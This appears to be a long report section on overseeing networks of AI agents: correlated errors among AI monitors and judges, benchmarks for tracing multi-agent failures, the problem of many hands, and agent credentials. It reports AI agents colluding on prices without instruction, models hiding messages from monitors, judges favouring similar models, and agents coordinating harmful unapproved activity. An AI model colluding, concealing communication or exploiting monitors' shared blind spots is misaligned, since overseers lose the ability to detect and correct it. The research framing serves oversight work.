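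Even when models differ in what they can answer, it can be hard to choose the right one for each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 models a set of hard exam questions. The best model answered 85.0% correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97.0%, so the models' knowledge differed. On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four routers, which are programs that choose a model for each question. The best of them captured only 9% of the possible gain. Another router, a language model given a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the same model.

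Agents in a market would have access to different things, which exam questions don't capture. However capable a model is, it cannot read a hospital's stock records unless the hospital lets it. Tomašev and colleagues also argue that many businesses will choose a cheap specialist that is good enough over an expensive general model. Many agents might therefore persist even after one model could do everything.

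DeepMind's researchers see an advantage in agents that are copies of one model, since copies may coordinate easily and have fewer conflicting goals. But their shared origin is a serious drawback if they are meant to catch one another's errors.

### What local actors know

Economists, most notably Friedrich Hayek, have argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among the people in it. A pharmacist knows which patient cannot wait until Monday and which wholesaler tends to send the wrong thing. Nobody writes most of this down, and some of it is out of date within hours. Prices let people act on such knowledge without explaining it. If a hospital offers more for a scarce drug, suppliers can respond without knowing why. Tomašev and colleagues apply the argument to AI and expect an economy of specialised agents to find and meet people's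 needs far more efficiently than a centralised model could.

Local knowledge matters for oversight too. When the hospital in the earlier example received hydroxyzine instead of hydralazine, its staff were best placed to notice the mistake, although they didn't. A distant inspector with thousands of orders to review would have seen only a substitution that both sides had apparently accepted.

Drexler, perhaps surprisingly, gives the best reply. Machines can pool detailed experience, which people find hard to pass on. Self-driving cars can send their records to one centre, which trains better driving software, tests it and copies it to every car. If one car would meet a certain hazard once in a hundred years, a fleet of 100,000 would meet it about a thousand times a year, and the centre could correct the software after the first few. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete.

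Pooling works well for facts that sensors record and owners are willing to share. It works less well when people have a reason to keep something from the centre, or don't know that a fact matters until a decision depends on it. A centre that corrects every car at once can also give every car the same new fault. AI has probably weakened the argument from dispersed knowledge where that knowledge is a routine skill such as driving, but much less where it concerns what people want or are hiding.

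### Rivals with names and something to lose

Brin's proposal relies most directly on AI systems to police one another. In WIRED he describes three futures that people commonly expect: a few institutions run AI, which he likens to feudalism; AI spreads chaotically in endless copies; or AI merges into a single despot. He would prefer distinct AIs of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a physical home. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct would earn a reward, such as more memory or processing power. People and other AIs would decline to do business with any AI that refused to identify itself.

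Brin gives two main reasons. Soon only AI systems may be quick enough to catch other AI systems that lie or cheat, and rivals can report bad behaviour that no legislator thought to define in advance. He points to lawyers, companies and scientists, whose competition he thinks has restrained powerful people better than any code of ethics. His conditions, set out in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, were that the AIs should have diverse designs and minds and compete fairly in a generally open environment. Brin (2026) still recommends this remedy, though he ends the WIRED essay by admitting that he doesn't know whether it will work.

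The human rivalries Brin admires, such as that between opposing lawyers, are overseen by someone like a judge, who can follow the case and whom neither side employs. If AI systems become too fast and clever for human regulators, as Brin expects, human judges may also be unable to tell true accusations from ingenious false ones, and rewards for accusing others would encourage both. Brin deliberately does not specify the court's procedures.

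Having AI systems check one another may help partly because misconduct is often harder to find than to confirm. An AI might search a million transactions for one forged invoice, which a human auditor could then check in minutes. That would not help much with subtler offences, such as advice with a slight but persistent slant. The systems might also benefit from keeping quiet about one another's misconduct. Even if they were honest and eager to report it, they would miss any misconduct that none of them could detect.

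### Why watchers must fail independently

Suppose three watchers each miss 30% of violations. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that all three watchers share a blind spot covering 20% of violations. Each still misses 30% overall, so it must miss 12.5% of the remaining violations, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Together, the three then miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or 20.2%, of violations. That is more than seven times as many as before, even though a test of any single watcher would give the same result.

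| Number of watchers | All miss, if failures are independent | All miss, with a shared 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a general formula for how often two watchers both miss a violation. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if the errors are independent), the share that both miss is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). In the blind-spot example ρ is about 0.58, so the formula gives the 9% that independent watchers would both miss, plus another 12.3% from the correlation. Making the watchers less alike or making each of them better would therefore improve the pair.

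Chen proved that with three or more watchers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to show how often all of them fail at once. If three watchers each miss half of all violations, and the errors of every pair look independent when tested alone, all three together might still miss anywhere from none of the violations to a quarter of them, depending on how often the third misses the violations that the other two both miss. An overseer therefore has to test the whole group on the same cases.

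Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers of defence they propose for an agent market to protect it well if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 349 models on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 on another, Helm, using multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 13% and 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no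 public connection between them.

They also simulated how this could affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. With real models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for every job, but an applicant whom one model ranks too low cannot count on another model to rank them more fairly.

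*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closest to the three-watcher example. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, but would have been on fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

Kohli expressed the overlap as a number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, the panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some shared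 errors may be interpretations common among models but not among people. Groups of human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

Newer models have the same problem. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest available in June 2026, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and the answer key might be wrong for some problems that every model failed. But the models also failed together on 7.9% of a set of programming tasks, which Chen marked by running the code.

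Models' mistakes may overlap more as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even after the researchers adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If that continues, AI monitors will be less likely to catch what other monitors miss, just as people come to rely on them more.

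A panel's value depends on how it combines its members' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), by contrast, 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops together outperformed every individual judge, even though they were worth only about 2.6 votes.

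On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model had the right answer, though some of those answers were lucky guesses. This supports Brin's case, since a whistle-blower does not need a majority. But a system that acts on any single alarm gets more false alarms with every watcher it adds. Suppose 10 deals in 1,000 are violations, and three independent watchers each catch 70% of them but also flag 2% of honest deals. Together they catch nearly all ten violations but also flag about 58 honest deals. Someone then has to sort the violations from the false alarms, and if another language model does this, it may make the same errors as the watchers.

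All these studies used questions or short judgements, and none followed agents watching other agents at work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses one real case, the 2026 Hugging Face hack, to illustrate how a population of near-identical agents can fail together. In the hack, hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused.

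### Judges that favour models like themselves

A watcher that shares another model's mistakes also tends to overrate that model. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this link reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges, but it remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

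A judge can favour similar models without anything like loyalty, because similar models make the same mistakes and the judge marks those mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones, because a judge marks down correct answers to questions it gets wrong itself. A network in which older agents check newer and more capable ones would run into both errors.

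Favouritism is easy to overstate, because a judge may prefer models from its own family simply because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated favouritism from quality by comparing how different judges rated the same family of models. Across 9,312 judgements by models from four families, each family's judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers also reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

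### What makes watchers independent

Choosing watchers from different developers makes their errors less correlated, but may do little to reduce the number of errors they share. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to see whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose slightly. The correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from each model's own error rate. An accurate watcher from the same family may therefore be more useful than an inaccurate one from another developer.

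Different training data should matter more than a different developer, because models from two developers can learn the same errors if they are trained on the same text or on each other's output. Even using a different type of system may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge, from other vendors, and found that they made many of the same errors. Possible causes include shared training, unwritten marking conventions, and disagreement among the human raters.

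Labels such as "different provider" are unreliable, so overseers need to measure independence. Tieman and Markou measured it by compressing 38 models' responses to everyday prompts. If two models' responses compress better together than their length and mix of characters would predict, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared somewhat fewer errors on all ten sets of test questions. Panels of five models chosen for such differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not help once this measure was held constant.

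Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models say yes to both, they must share an error. The test misses models that are consistently wrong, which accept the false claim and reject the true one. An overseer could find more of these errors by planting known violations and counting how many no checker catches.

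A watcher has to report violations as well as detect them. Separate owners make reporting more likely, since one owner could tell two very different watchers to stay silent. Incentives also matter, because a watcher paid by the agent's operator has a reason to be lenient and a competitor has a reason to exaggerate. An insurer that must pay for any damage has better incentives, since it loses money on the violations it misses and loses customers if it keeps accusing honest ones.

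Some of the most independent monitors may not be language models. In the hospital case, a barcode scanner that compared the crate with the original order would have flagged the hydroxyzine, however plausible the substitution looked to the two purchasing agents.

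## How responsibility gets lost in a network of agents

Even after a violation is caught, it can be hard to say who was responsible for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called one source of this difficulty the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

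People usually blame someone for a harm only if they helped to cause it, knew or should have known that it might happen, and could have acted differently. Large organisations spread these conditions over many people. One person may start a harmful process without knowing where it leads, while another can see where it leads but has no authority to stop it. Thompson wanted to judge each official by their own contribution. He thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top or to blame everybody equally.

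The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, poor testing, cryptic error messages and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the hospitals all contributed. Nissenbaum also noticed that people tend to blame the computer instead of asking who built it badly.

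Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem in large networks of AI agents, and warn that central oversight of such networks may be impossible.

### The wrong delivery, one handover at a time

The hospital that ordered hydralazine and received hydroxyzine shows how the conditions for blame come apart. Suppose investigators eventually piece together the following account.

A pharmacist asked the hospital's purchasing agent for 200 vials by morning. The pharmacist could have forbidden substitutes but didn't think to, because no human buyer would have accepted a different drug.

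The purchasing agent passed the order to the wholesaler's sales agent. Hydralazine was out of stock, and the wholesaler had told its agent to offer the closest available product for anything out of stock. That policy works well for gloves and bandages. The managers who wrote it knew nothing about this order, and the sales agent had no information about the patients.

The offer then went back to the purchasing agent, which accepted it to meet the deadline. The model's developer had trained it to finish tasks but didn't know that a hospital would let it buy medicines unsupervised. The hospital knew the model was buying medicines, but not that it could confuse two similar names.

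The courier's agent arranged the delivery. The courier helped cause the harm in that the crate would not have arrived without the courier, but the crate was sealed and the courier had no right to open it.

Finally, the crate reached the hospital's staff. They are the easiest people to blame, because they could have read the label and had the authority to send the vials back. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

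Several people and agents could each have prevented the harm to the patient by acting differently, but none of them clearly meets all the conditions for blame. Courts can partly address this through joint liability, which lets the patient recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers and leaves them to divide the bill. The patient doesn't have to work out how responsible each company was, but the companies still do, to decide who pays what. A careful company that expects to pay for a careless one also has less reason to be careful.

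The hospital at least knows which companies were involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a harder case. A householder lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection, and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Signed records of delegation could show on whose authority that agent acted, but not whether it had good reason to approve what others proposed.

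### Finding the agent and the step

Who&When, released in 2025, was the first benchmark to test how well AI systems can trace such failures. It contains logs of 184 failed runs by 127 teams of language-model agents. For each run, experts marked the agent and the step responsible for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

Researchers then tested whether language models could find the same agent and step. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. A log has many more steps than agents, and later steps often repeat an earlier mistake.

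Methods for tracing failures to their source improved quickly in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for identifying the step responsible. Its system first maps which steps used information or instructions from earlier ones. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and then uses a language model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. A second agent compared two rankings at step 16 but left out the film *Demon Slayer*, so step 19 reported five shared films instead of six. The system identified step 16 as the source of the failure, since the table was correct. Over all 184 failures, it identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time.

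Following the handovers seems to matter more than using a stronger model. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through the steps that fed into it. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this method found the right step in 46.2% of the same failures, against 28.3% when the model read the whole log. Reading the whole log found the right step in only two of the 58 logs from hand-built teams, which average about 52 steps.

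In those tests, the investigating model was given the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) withheld that answer in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, and their method still found 32.8% of the faulty steps in the hand-built teams and 50.0% in automatically generated teams, whose logs are much shorter. Random guesses would have found about 4% and 19%, respectively.

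Failures in long logs remain difficult to trace. Luo and colleagues also used LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, and their best result for identifying the exact step at fault was 23.6%.

| Test and method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
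| LongRCA, Luo and colleagues | 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Who&When Pro sample with planted errors, Deng and colleagues | 300 (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The high scores in the last row come from a different kind of test. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures that its creators made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then planting one error. The step where each error occurred is therefore certain, but planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system that found the exact step in 90.9% of the text runs with planted errors. A version trained on natural failures from another benchmark found the exact step in only 27.1% of those failures.

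Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one reason for the gap. In 310 of 311 runs by one of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted it. Always picking the last step with reasoning would therefore be right 99.7% of the time, without any need to read the content. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while general models without that training lost at most nine. A company that offered such a trained model's verdict in court could cite its near-perfect accuracy, even though that figure would be very weak evidence that the model can find the step that caused a failure.

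On natural failures, even the system with the best step score would identify the wrong agent more than a quarter of the time. Its 72% accuracy is an average over many research tasks. It doesn't give the probability that the system is right in one dispute about medicines, although it may seem to meet a civil court's standard of "more likely than not". The tools are more useful for deciding where a human investigator should look first. On a set of 126 natural failures, the first choice of the system that Duan and colleagues built was the faulty step 37.5% of the time, but its top three choices included that step 77.8% of the time.

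There is also evidence that AI investigators can do well on easier questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), an AI investigator that could run the code and tests itself sorted failures in software tasks by cause. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people was 0.833, close to the 0.929 that people reached with one another. Weaker models too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes. In a dispute, that kind of bias would consistently favour whoever supplied the agent.

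### What a useful log contains

Failures are hard to trace partly because the records are incomplete. Who&When recorded what each agent produced but not what it had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases a developer could not reliably find the cause from such records. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures with full records of the agents' inputs, instructions and system design. Their standard method found the step that caused the failure 17% of the time with outputs alone and 30% with the full record. It named the right agent 54% of the time with outputs alone and 66% with the full record.

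In the hospital case, investigators would need the exact offer the purchasing agent received, the agent's standing instructions and the wholesaler's policy on substitutes. A developer can collect all this for its own system, but in a network, one company's agent acts on the outputs of another's, and each company has a reason to keep its instructions private. The hospital and the wholesaler already disagree about whether an acceptance was ever sent. The benchmarks each give the investigator a single agreed log, so their scores probably overstate how well an investigator would do with dealings between companies.

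A complete log can still leave the cause uncertain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished log what caused a failure and what merely happened before it. They need to restore the agent to a saved state, change one thing and let it continue. For example, they could restore the purchasing agent to the moment before it accepted the hydroxyzine, then run it 100 times with the deadline and 100 times without it. If it accepted the substitute in 60 runs with the deadline and 5 without it, the deadline would be part of the explanation.

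Restoring an agent accurately is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it too removed every difference. Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model, so investigators would have to compare many runs. They would also need the developer to keep the old version of the model available.

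Chen and colleagues found only a modest gain from re-running. It raised step accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### More than one defensible culprit

Better evidence won't settle every case, because experts who read the same log can disagree about what should have happened. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One might think an agent should have searched the web first, for example, while another saw nothing wrong with starting from code. The researchers conclude that tests with a single right answer underrate AI systems that investigate failures, because they mark other reasonable answers as wrong. Having several reasonable answers helps people repair a system, since they can fix more than one weak point, but it is less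 helpful to a court that has to decide who pays.

The benchmarks assign responsibility differently. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome, while TraceElephant attributes it to the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker. For the wrong delivery, the Who&When rule points towards the exchange between the hospital's purchasing agent and the wholesaler's sales agent, and the TraceElephant rule towards the staff who should have checked the crate. Investigators cannot choose between these rules by examining logs, because the rules reflect a choice about who owed what to whom.

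One proposal is to assign duties in advance to whoever assembles the system, since assemblers decide which agents to connect, what each may do and who checks the results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) supports this with a review of earlier research. In one study of more than 1,600 runs, poor coordination and system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models. Another study, of about 10,000 runs, found that giving an agent a badly specified plan was worse than giving it no plan.

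The hospital is the natural party to hold responsible, because it chose to let an agent buy medicines. Requiring a pharmacist to approve every substitution would have cost little and made the later argument over responsibility much shorter. This way of assigning responsibility works less well when agents find one another through an open directory, because each company connects only its own agent and nobody designs the whole chain.

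A single developer's system can also include many agents. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for instance, can direct up to 100, according to Arbel and colleagues. Its developer may find it just as hard to discover which agent made the decisive mistake. But all the agents have the same legal owner, which can't defend itself by blaming one of them. As long as a court can make the owner pay, the owner also has a financial reason to trace the fault.

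### Collusion without an agreement

A perfect log shows who is responsible only if it records a wrongful act, and sellers can collude to raise prices without committing one. Suppose two wholesalers each earn £5,000 a day at a high price. One could earn £8,000 for a day by undercutting the other, but the rival would then cut its price too, and each would earn £2,000 a day until prices recovered. If that took five days, the first wholesaler would gain £3,000 on the first day and lose £15,000 over the next five. Each can work this out from the other's past behaviour, so they can both keep the price high without exchanging a message.

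The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple algorithms can learn to do this, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their simulated sellers learned by trial and error which prices brought the most profit. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The economists measured the result as

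(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 when the sellers do as well as a monopolist. Two sellers reached about 0.85 in the main example. Three reached 0.64 and four reached 0.56, so extra competitors helped buyers but didn't restore competition. When the economists forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded with a cut of its own, and both then returned to high prices over the next few rounds.

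These algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so it was easy to doubt that the result mattered outside the laboratory. Language models start with a good deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, again without any instruction to collude. Small changes in wording had large effects on prices, which were higher when the instructions stressed long-run profit than when they mentioned that lower prices increase sales.

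To find collusion, competition law usually requires some form of agreement or coordination, and a high price that rivals reach by watching each other is often legal. If two AI agents reached a high price this way, their logs would show that they studied the market and set profitable prices, and their owners could truthfully deny any plan to collude. Agents that do communicate might hide it. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, 2024) studied how models could conceal messages inside ordinary-looking text, and found that the ability was limited at the time but greater in the most capable model tested.

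An authority could look for collusion in the agents' behaviour rather than in their messages. It might copy a pricing agent, show it a false record in which a rival cuts its price, and see whether it retaliates. The history an agent sees can change what it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers replaced most of one model's memory of a repeated cooperation game with invented records of cooperation, and the model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. Such a test would show that an agent punishes price cuts, but legislators would still have to decide whether an owner who never asked for that strategy should answer for it.

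Monitoring the whole market would help choose which agents to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest mapping dealings between agents and watching for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. They want to detect general intelligence emerging in a group, but a similar map might also reveal sellers that respond to one another unusually closely. The map would miss agents that coordinate only through public prices.

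### When every agent does its job

Agents can also do collective damage while competing hard and serving their principals faithfully. Suppose ten hospitals each need 100 vials a month from a wholesaler that has 1,000. Each has told its purchasing agent never to run out, so each agent orders 150. The wholesaler fills the orders as they arrive. The first six hospitals get 150 vials each, which is 300 more in total than they need. The seventh gets the last 100, and the other three get none.

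Every agent followed its instructions, and none made a decisive error. If one of the first six agents had ordered only 100, the extra 50 would have gone to the seventh hospital, and the last three would still have received nothing. In the wrong delivery, a correction at any of several points would have saved the patient, but no single correction would have prevented this shortage.

If the orders arrive in a random sequence, each hospital has a 30% chance of getting nothing, although all ten would be supplied if each ordered 100. A hospital that ordered 100 on its own would still face the 30% chance and would have no spare vials for the following month. Like the teams in the race model, the hospitals would all gain from a limit that none has reason to adopt alone.

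The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a much larger version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). A multipolar failure is a disaster caused by the interaction of many powerful actors, with no single one in control. In Critch's main story, companies hand more and more management to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for people to follow, and eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. Replacing any one company would change little, because another would take over its role.

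Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that AI systems which let their own owners die are not really serving them. Loyal and capable advisers would warn their owners about the danger and could help them negotiate a way out. The hospitals' agents could warn them about the hoarding, and ten hospitals could probably agree on a limit. But millions of companies in rival countries would find it much harder to agree, even if every one of them understood the problem.

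Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without any sudden disaster. Economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces these people, institutions have less need to keep them content. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, may be less responsive to its citizens, as some oil-rich states are. Those companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes people's loss of influence harder to reverse. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. This is a forecast. Governments can still tax AI profits and protect voting rights, but people would need to use that power before they lost much of it.

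Some remedies for the problem of many hands would work better here than others. Looking for a guilty agent does not help when none is guilty. Joint liability could still help the hospitals, since ten hospitals that had to share the cost of every shortage would have a reason to agree on a limit beforehand. A duty on whoever runs the market would be simpler, because the wholesaler sees all the orders and could cap each at 100 vials. Nobody in a whole economy is in that position. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence AI systems have over economic and political life, so that people can detect a decline in human influence that would not show up in any one company's logs. It would mostly be up to governments to act on those measurements, but their attention to their citizens might already have weakened as part of that decline.

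## Credentials that tie an agent's action to someone who answers for it

Digital signatures would have settled the dispute between the hospital and the wholesaler over whether the hospital's agent accepted the hydroxyzine, because the wholesaler would have had to produce an acceptance signed by the agent. Signed credentials would also have let the wholesaler check, before shipping, whom the agent was buying for and what it was allowed to buy.

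### Keys and signatures

A digital signature depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. If someone changes one digit of an order after the agent has signed it, the check fails.

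RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Software first reduces the message to a short number, say 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which matches the message. A message that reduced to 5 would not match. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far harder to split.

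A valid signature shows that somebody used a certain private key, but somebody else has to vouch that the key belongs to, say, a hospital.

### The life of one credential

A credential is an issuer's digitally signed statement about a holder, which a third party, the verifier, can check. Suppose the hospital issues one to its purchasing agent for the hydralazine order. The agent has its own pair of keys, and the private key never leaves the machine the agent runs on.

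A pharmacist asks for hydralazine at 6 p.m. The hospital's identity system checks that the pharmacist may order medicines and that the hospital runs the agent requesting the credential. It then writes a short statement that the holder of a specific public key may spend up to £2,000 on hydralazine for the hospital until 8 a.m. the next day. The system adds a serial number and signs the statement with the hospital's private key.

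The agent sends the wholesaler its credential with the order. A stolen copy would look identical, so the wholesaler's software replies with a random number, which the agent signs with its private key. A thief who had copied only the credential could not produce this signature.

The wholesaler's software next checks the hospital's signature and the expiry time, looks up the serial number in a list of credentials that issuers have revoked early, and finally compares the order with the limits. To check the signature, it needs the hospital's real public key, which it would usually get from a registry, so whoever runs the registry has a good deal of power.

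Revocation often takes effect with a delay. If the hospital discovers at 9 p.m. that someone has hijacked its agent, it can revoke the credential at once, but a wholesaler that downloads the list of revoked credentials once an hour might accept orders until 10. Short lifetimes help by limiting how long a stolen credential works. A thief who steals a 90-day credential at a random moment can use it for 45 days on average, compared with about five minutes for a ten-minute credential. Many systems therefore issue very short-lived credentials and renew them automatically.

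Both companies then log the order, the credential's serial number, the result of each check and the signed acceptance. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently recording who delegated to whom, what the user wanted or how the agent's authority changed. Adding the pharmacist's original request to an entry such as "Order accepted, 19:04" would let investigators see where the agent departed from that request.

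### Binding, certification and IDs

The hospital's credential does several jobs, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates into identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person. Someone first has to establish who the person or company is, as a bank does when it opens an account, and then connect that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate. Other drivers can't tell the owner's name from the plate, but the police can look it up. Similarly, an intermediary could hold the name of an agent's owner and release it only when a court asks.

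Binding can also cover more than one person. An employee may use the agent, a manager may review its actions, and an insurer may have agreed to cover some of the damage. This helps with the problem of many hands, though only by giving investigators a list of names to start from. Binding also creates a store of personal information that thieves can steal, and it may discourage whistle-blowers who need to stay anonymous.

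Certification means making claims about the agent itself, and providing ways to check and revoke them. A certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how often a person reviews its actions, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Buyers could then favour agents with good certificates, which would encourage developers to earn them. But a certificate should contain only claims that someone can establish. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful guarantees about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. A claim about future behaviour may also go out of date as the agent keeps running.

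The company TRUSTe, later TrustArc, gave websites a privacy seal and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often didn't check them. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is probably because honest sites had less need for a seal. A dishonest operator might likewise want a certificate for its agents, so the certifiers need supervision too.

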